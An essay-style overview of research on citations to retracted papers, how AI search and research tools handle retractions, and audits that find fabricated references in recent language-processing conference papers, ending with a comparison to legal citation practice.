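*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined how biomedical articles cited retracted papers. It found 13,252 citing passages, mostly single sentences, in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. This cutoff allowed some time for authors who had submitted before the notice appeared. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

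In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 articles from 2005 that cited a paper after its retraction, and 13,927 from 2024. By their counts, these articles rose from 0.18% to about 1.4% of all biomedical articles. There are also more retracted papers to cite now, so the increase doesn't prove that authors have become less careful.

It is also unclear how much a retraction reduces citations, because papers get fewer citations as they age anyway. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a comparison of 172 clinical trial papers, all by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them, attached other warnings to 79 and left 70 unmarked. Citations rose and fell in much the same way for papers with and without notices. The notices came an average of five years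 after publication, when citations were already near their peak. Schneider doubted that results for one author's papers would apply more widely.

Authors notice some retractions. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism is probably the most notorious retracted paper in medicine. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 54 of the 61 works that cited it in 2018 documented the retraction. For less famous papers, an author may never see the notice. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science, the online successor to Garfield's index. The records identified the papers as retracted only in the field for article type, and the commenter's reference manager gave no alert.

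### AI tools and retracted papers

A language model that can't search has to rely on its training data to identify retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three such models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 29 of them and the worst 19. The models often answered that the text didn't mention a retraction. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing them to answer from the title and abstract.

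The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an unretracted article retracted. When given the full article, they did so in 55 of about 49,000 answers. Some of those answers also included an invented, detailed retraction notice, which would make the error very convincing.

AI tools with search can do better, but many haven't. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

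| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers included in overviews or lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three are built for research, but they did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools search their own collections of papers, which the companies don't regularly update with new retractions.

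Another test supports that explanation. According to an article republished by the AI Incident Database, Consensus used 18 of 21 retracted papers in its answers without mentioning the retractions. After the company added data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, Consensus cited only five of the same papers in a repeat test. Elicit, which removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, used five in the first test.

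A low count of answers based on retracted papers can also mean that a tool failed to find the papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also best at identifying the paper each question came from, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers without detecting that they were retracted.

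### Labels for support and disagreement

Software can now add the labels that Garfield left out, because it can process the full text of citing articles. The service scite shows the sentences in which later articles cite a paper. A classifier labels each sentence as supporting the paper, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

Authors rarely cite papers to disagree with them, so false alarms can make up a large share of the disagreements a classifier reports. The same thing happens when software checks a brief whose citations are mostly sound.

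Correct labels can mislead too. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study in which 119 of 131 citations to retracted psychology papers were positive, even though they came after the retractions. An accurate classifier would count many of those as support, so the reader also needs the retraction record, which an assistant may leave out. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay asked several tools about a retracted 2020 study of mentorship. Elicit and the web-based research agents flagged the retraction, but scite's assistant summarised the study without mentioning it.

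### Invented references in published papers

ACL, NAACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing, the field that studies language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all 17,842 papers from their 2024 and 2025 meetings, including workshops, and found 295 with at least one fabricated reference. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, had 154 of these papers (3.7% of its total).

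The researchers extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv, a free server for research papers, or a conference in the ACL family. A program compared their titles with four databases and flagged any without a close match. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fabrication. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. The true total is probably higher, because they did not check references to other journals and conferences.

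Most of the flags were false alarms caused by software that misread the page or the title:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that investigated only papers with four or more flags would usually be right to suspect them, but it would miss four-fifths of the papers with fabrications.

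A reference can be fabricated even if it has a working link or identifier. One such reference had a link that opened a real paper on another subject. Another had a preprint number ending in 12345, which belongs to someone else's paper.

A fabricated reference can also get into the databases people use to check citations. Google Scholar has an entry for a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cite. Google Scholar creates some entries from other papers' reference lists, so a reader who found the entry could mistake one author's error for independent confirmation.

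Two smaller audits also found fabricated references in published or posted papers. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)* confirmed 30 such references in 14 computing education papers. The number at SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference gave a real title but listed prominent researchers in the field, none of whom had written the paper.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors? (2026)* found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about AI, all in four of the papers. An earlier version of the audit had failed to extract any references from 16 papers, including three of those four. A checker should report when it can't read a reference list, because otherwise the paper will appear to have no fabricated references.

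### Limits on authors

Peer reviewers, who assess papers before a conference accepts them, could catch some of these references, but the papers in the language-processing study had a median of 39 references. ACL's reviewing system can also reject a late reviewer's own papers, so reviewers have much more reason to finish on time than to look up every reference.

Sakai and colleagues oppose penalizing authors just because a reference is fabricated. They point out that authors may have copied it from a faulty database and that ACL's online archive allows corrections. They would rather give authors software to check their references before submitting. Their argument is persuasive for a wrong page number or a missing author, but weaker for a paper that doesn't exist, because an author who copied the reference from Google Scholar still cited something they had never read.

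arXiv has limited what people can post. Its submissions doubled in two years, and moderators have struggled to keep up, according to Gault (2026). The server first barred computer science review papers that no journal or conference had published, because many seemed to be AI-generated. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, reports that AI-generated text was more common in reviews, but that other kinds of paper accounted for almost six times as many AI-generated papers. The ban therefore leaves most of them unaffected. It could also cut submissions on computers and society by half.

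Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). The server still received 42,000 new papers that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Even more might have arrived without the cap, so this figure doesn't prove that it failed. But the cap doesn't make anyone check the references in the papers.

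### Comparing science with the courts

Lawyers routinely check whether a case still stands, while scientists often cite retracted papers without noting the retraction. Judges and sanctions may explain the difference, but testing that would require measuring how often briefs cite overruled cases as current law, much as Hsiao and Schneider did for retracted papers.

The counts of invented references can't settle it either, because Charlotin's database lists only problems that courts noticed, while Sakai and colleagues searched every paper from three conferences. Wider use of AI has also probably raised both totals.

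Law and science differ in more than their penalties. A judge may decide a case on a single precedent, whereas scientists often cite papers as background, and a bad reference may leave their results unchanged. But a medical review that relies on a retracted trial could harm many patients. A judge and an opponent must respond to a brief, while a journal's readers have no duty to check anything. Far more articles than court decisions appear each year, so checking every reference by hand would take far more people.

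The retraction figures show that publishing a record doesn't make authors use it, but there are remedies besides a penalty. Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers once its developers added retraction data, and publicity seems to have been enough for Wakefield's paper.

A conference could measure the value of a penalty by dividing authors at random into three groups. The first would get no help, the second would get a reference checker before the deadline, and the third would get the same checker and a warning that the conference would reject any paper with an invented reference. The organisers would then check every submission by hand. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the checker helped, and comparing the last two would show how much the warning added.
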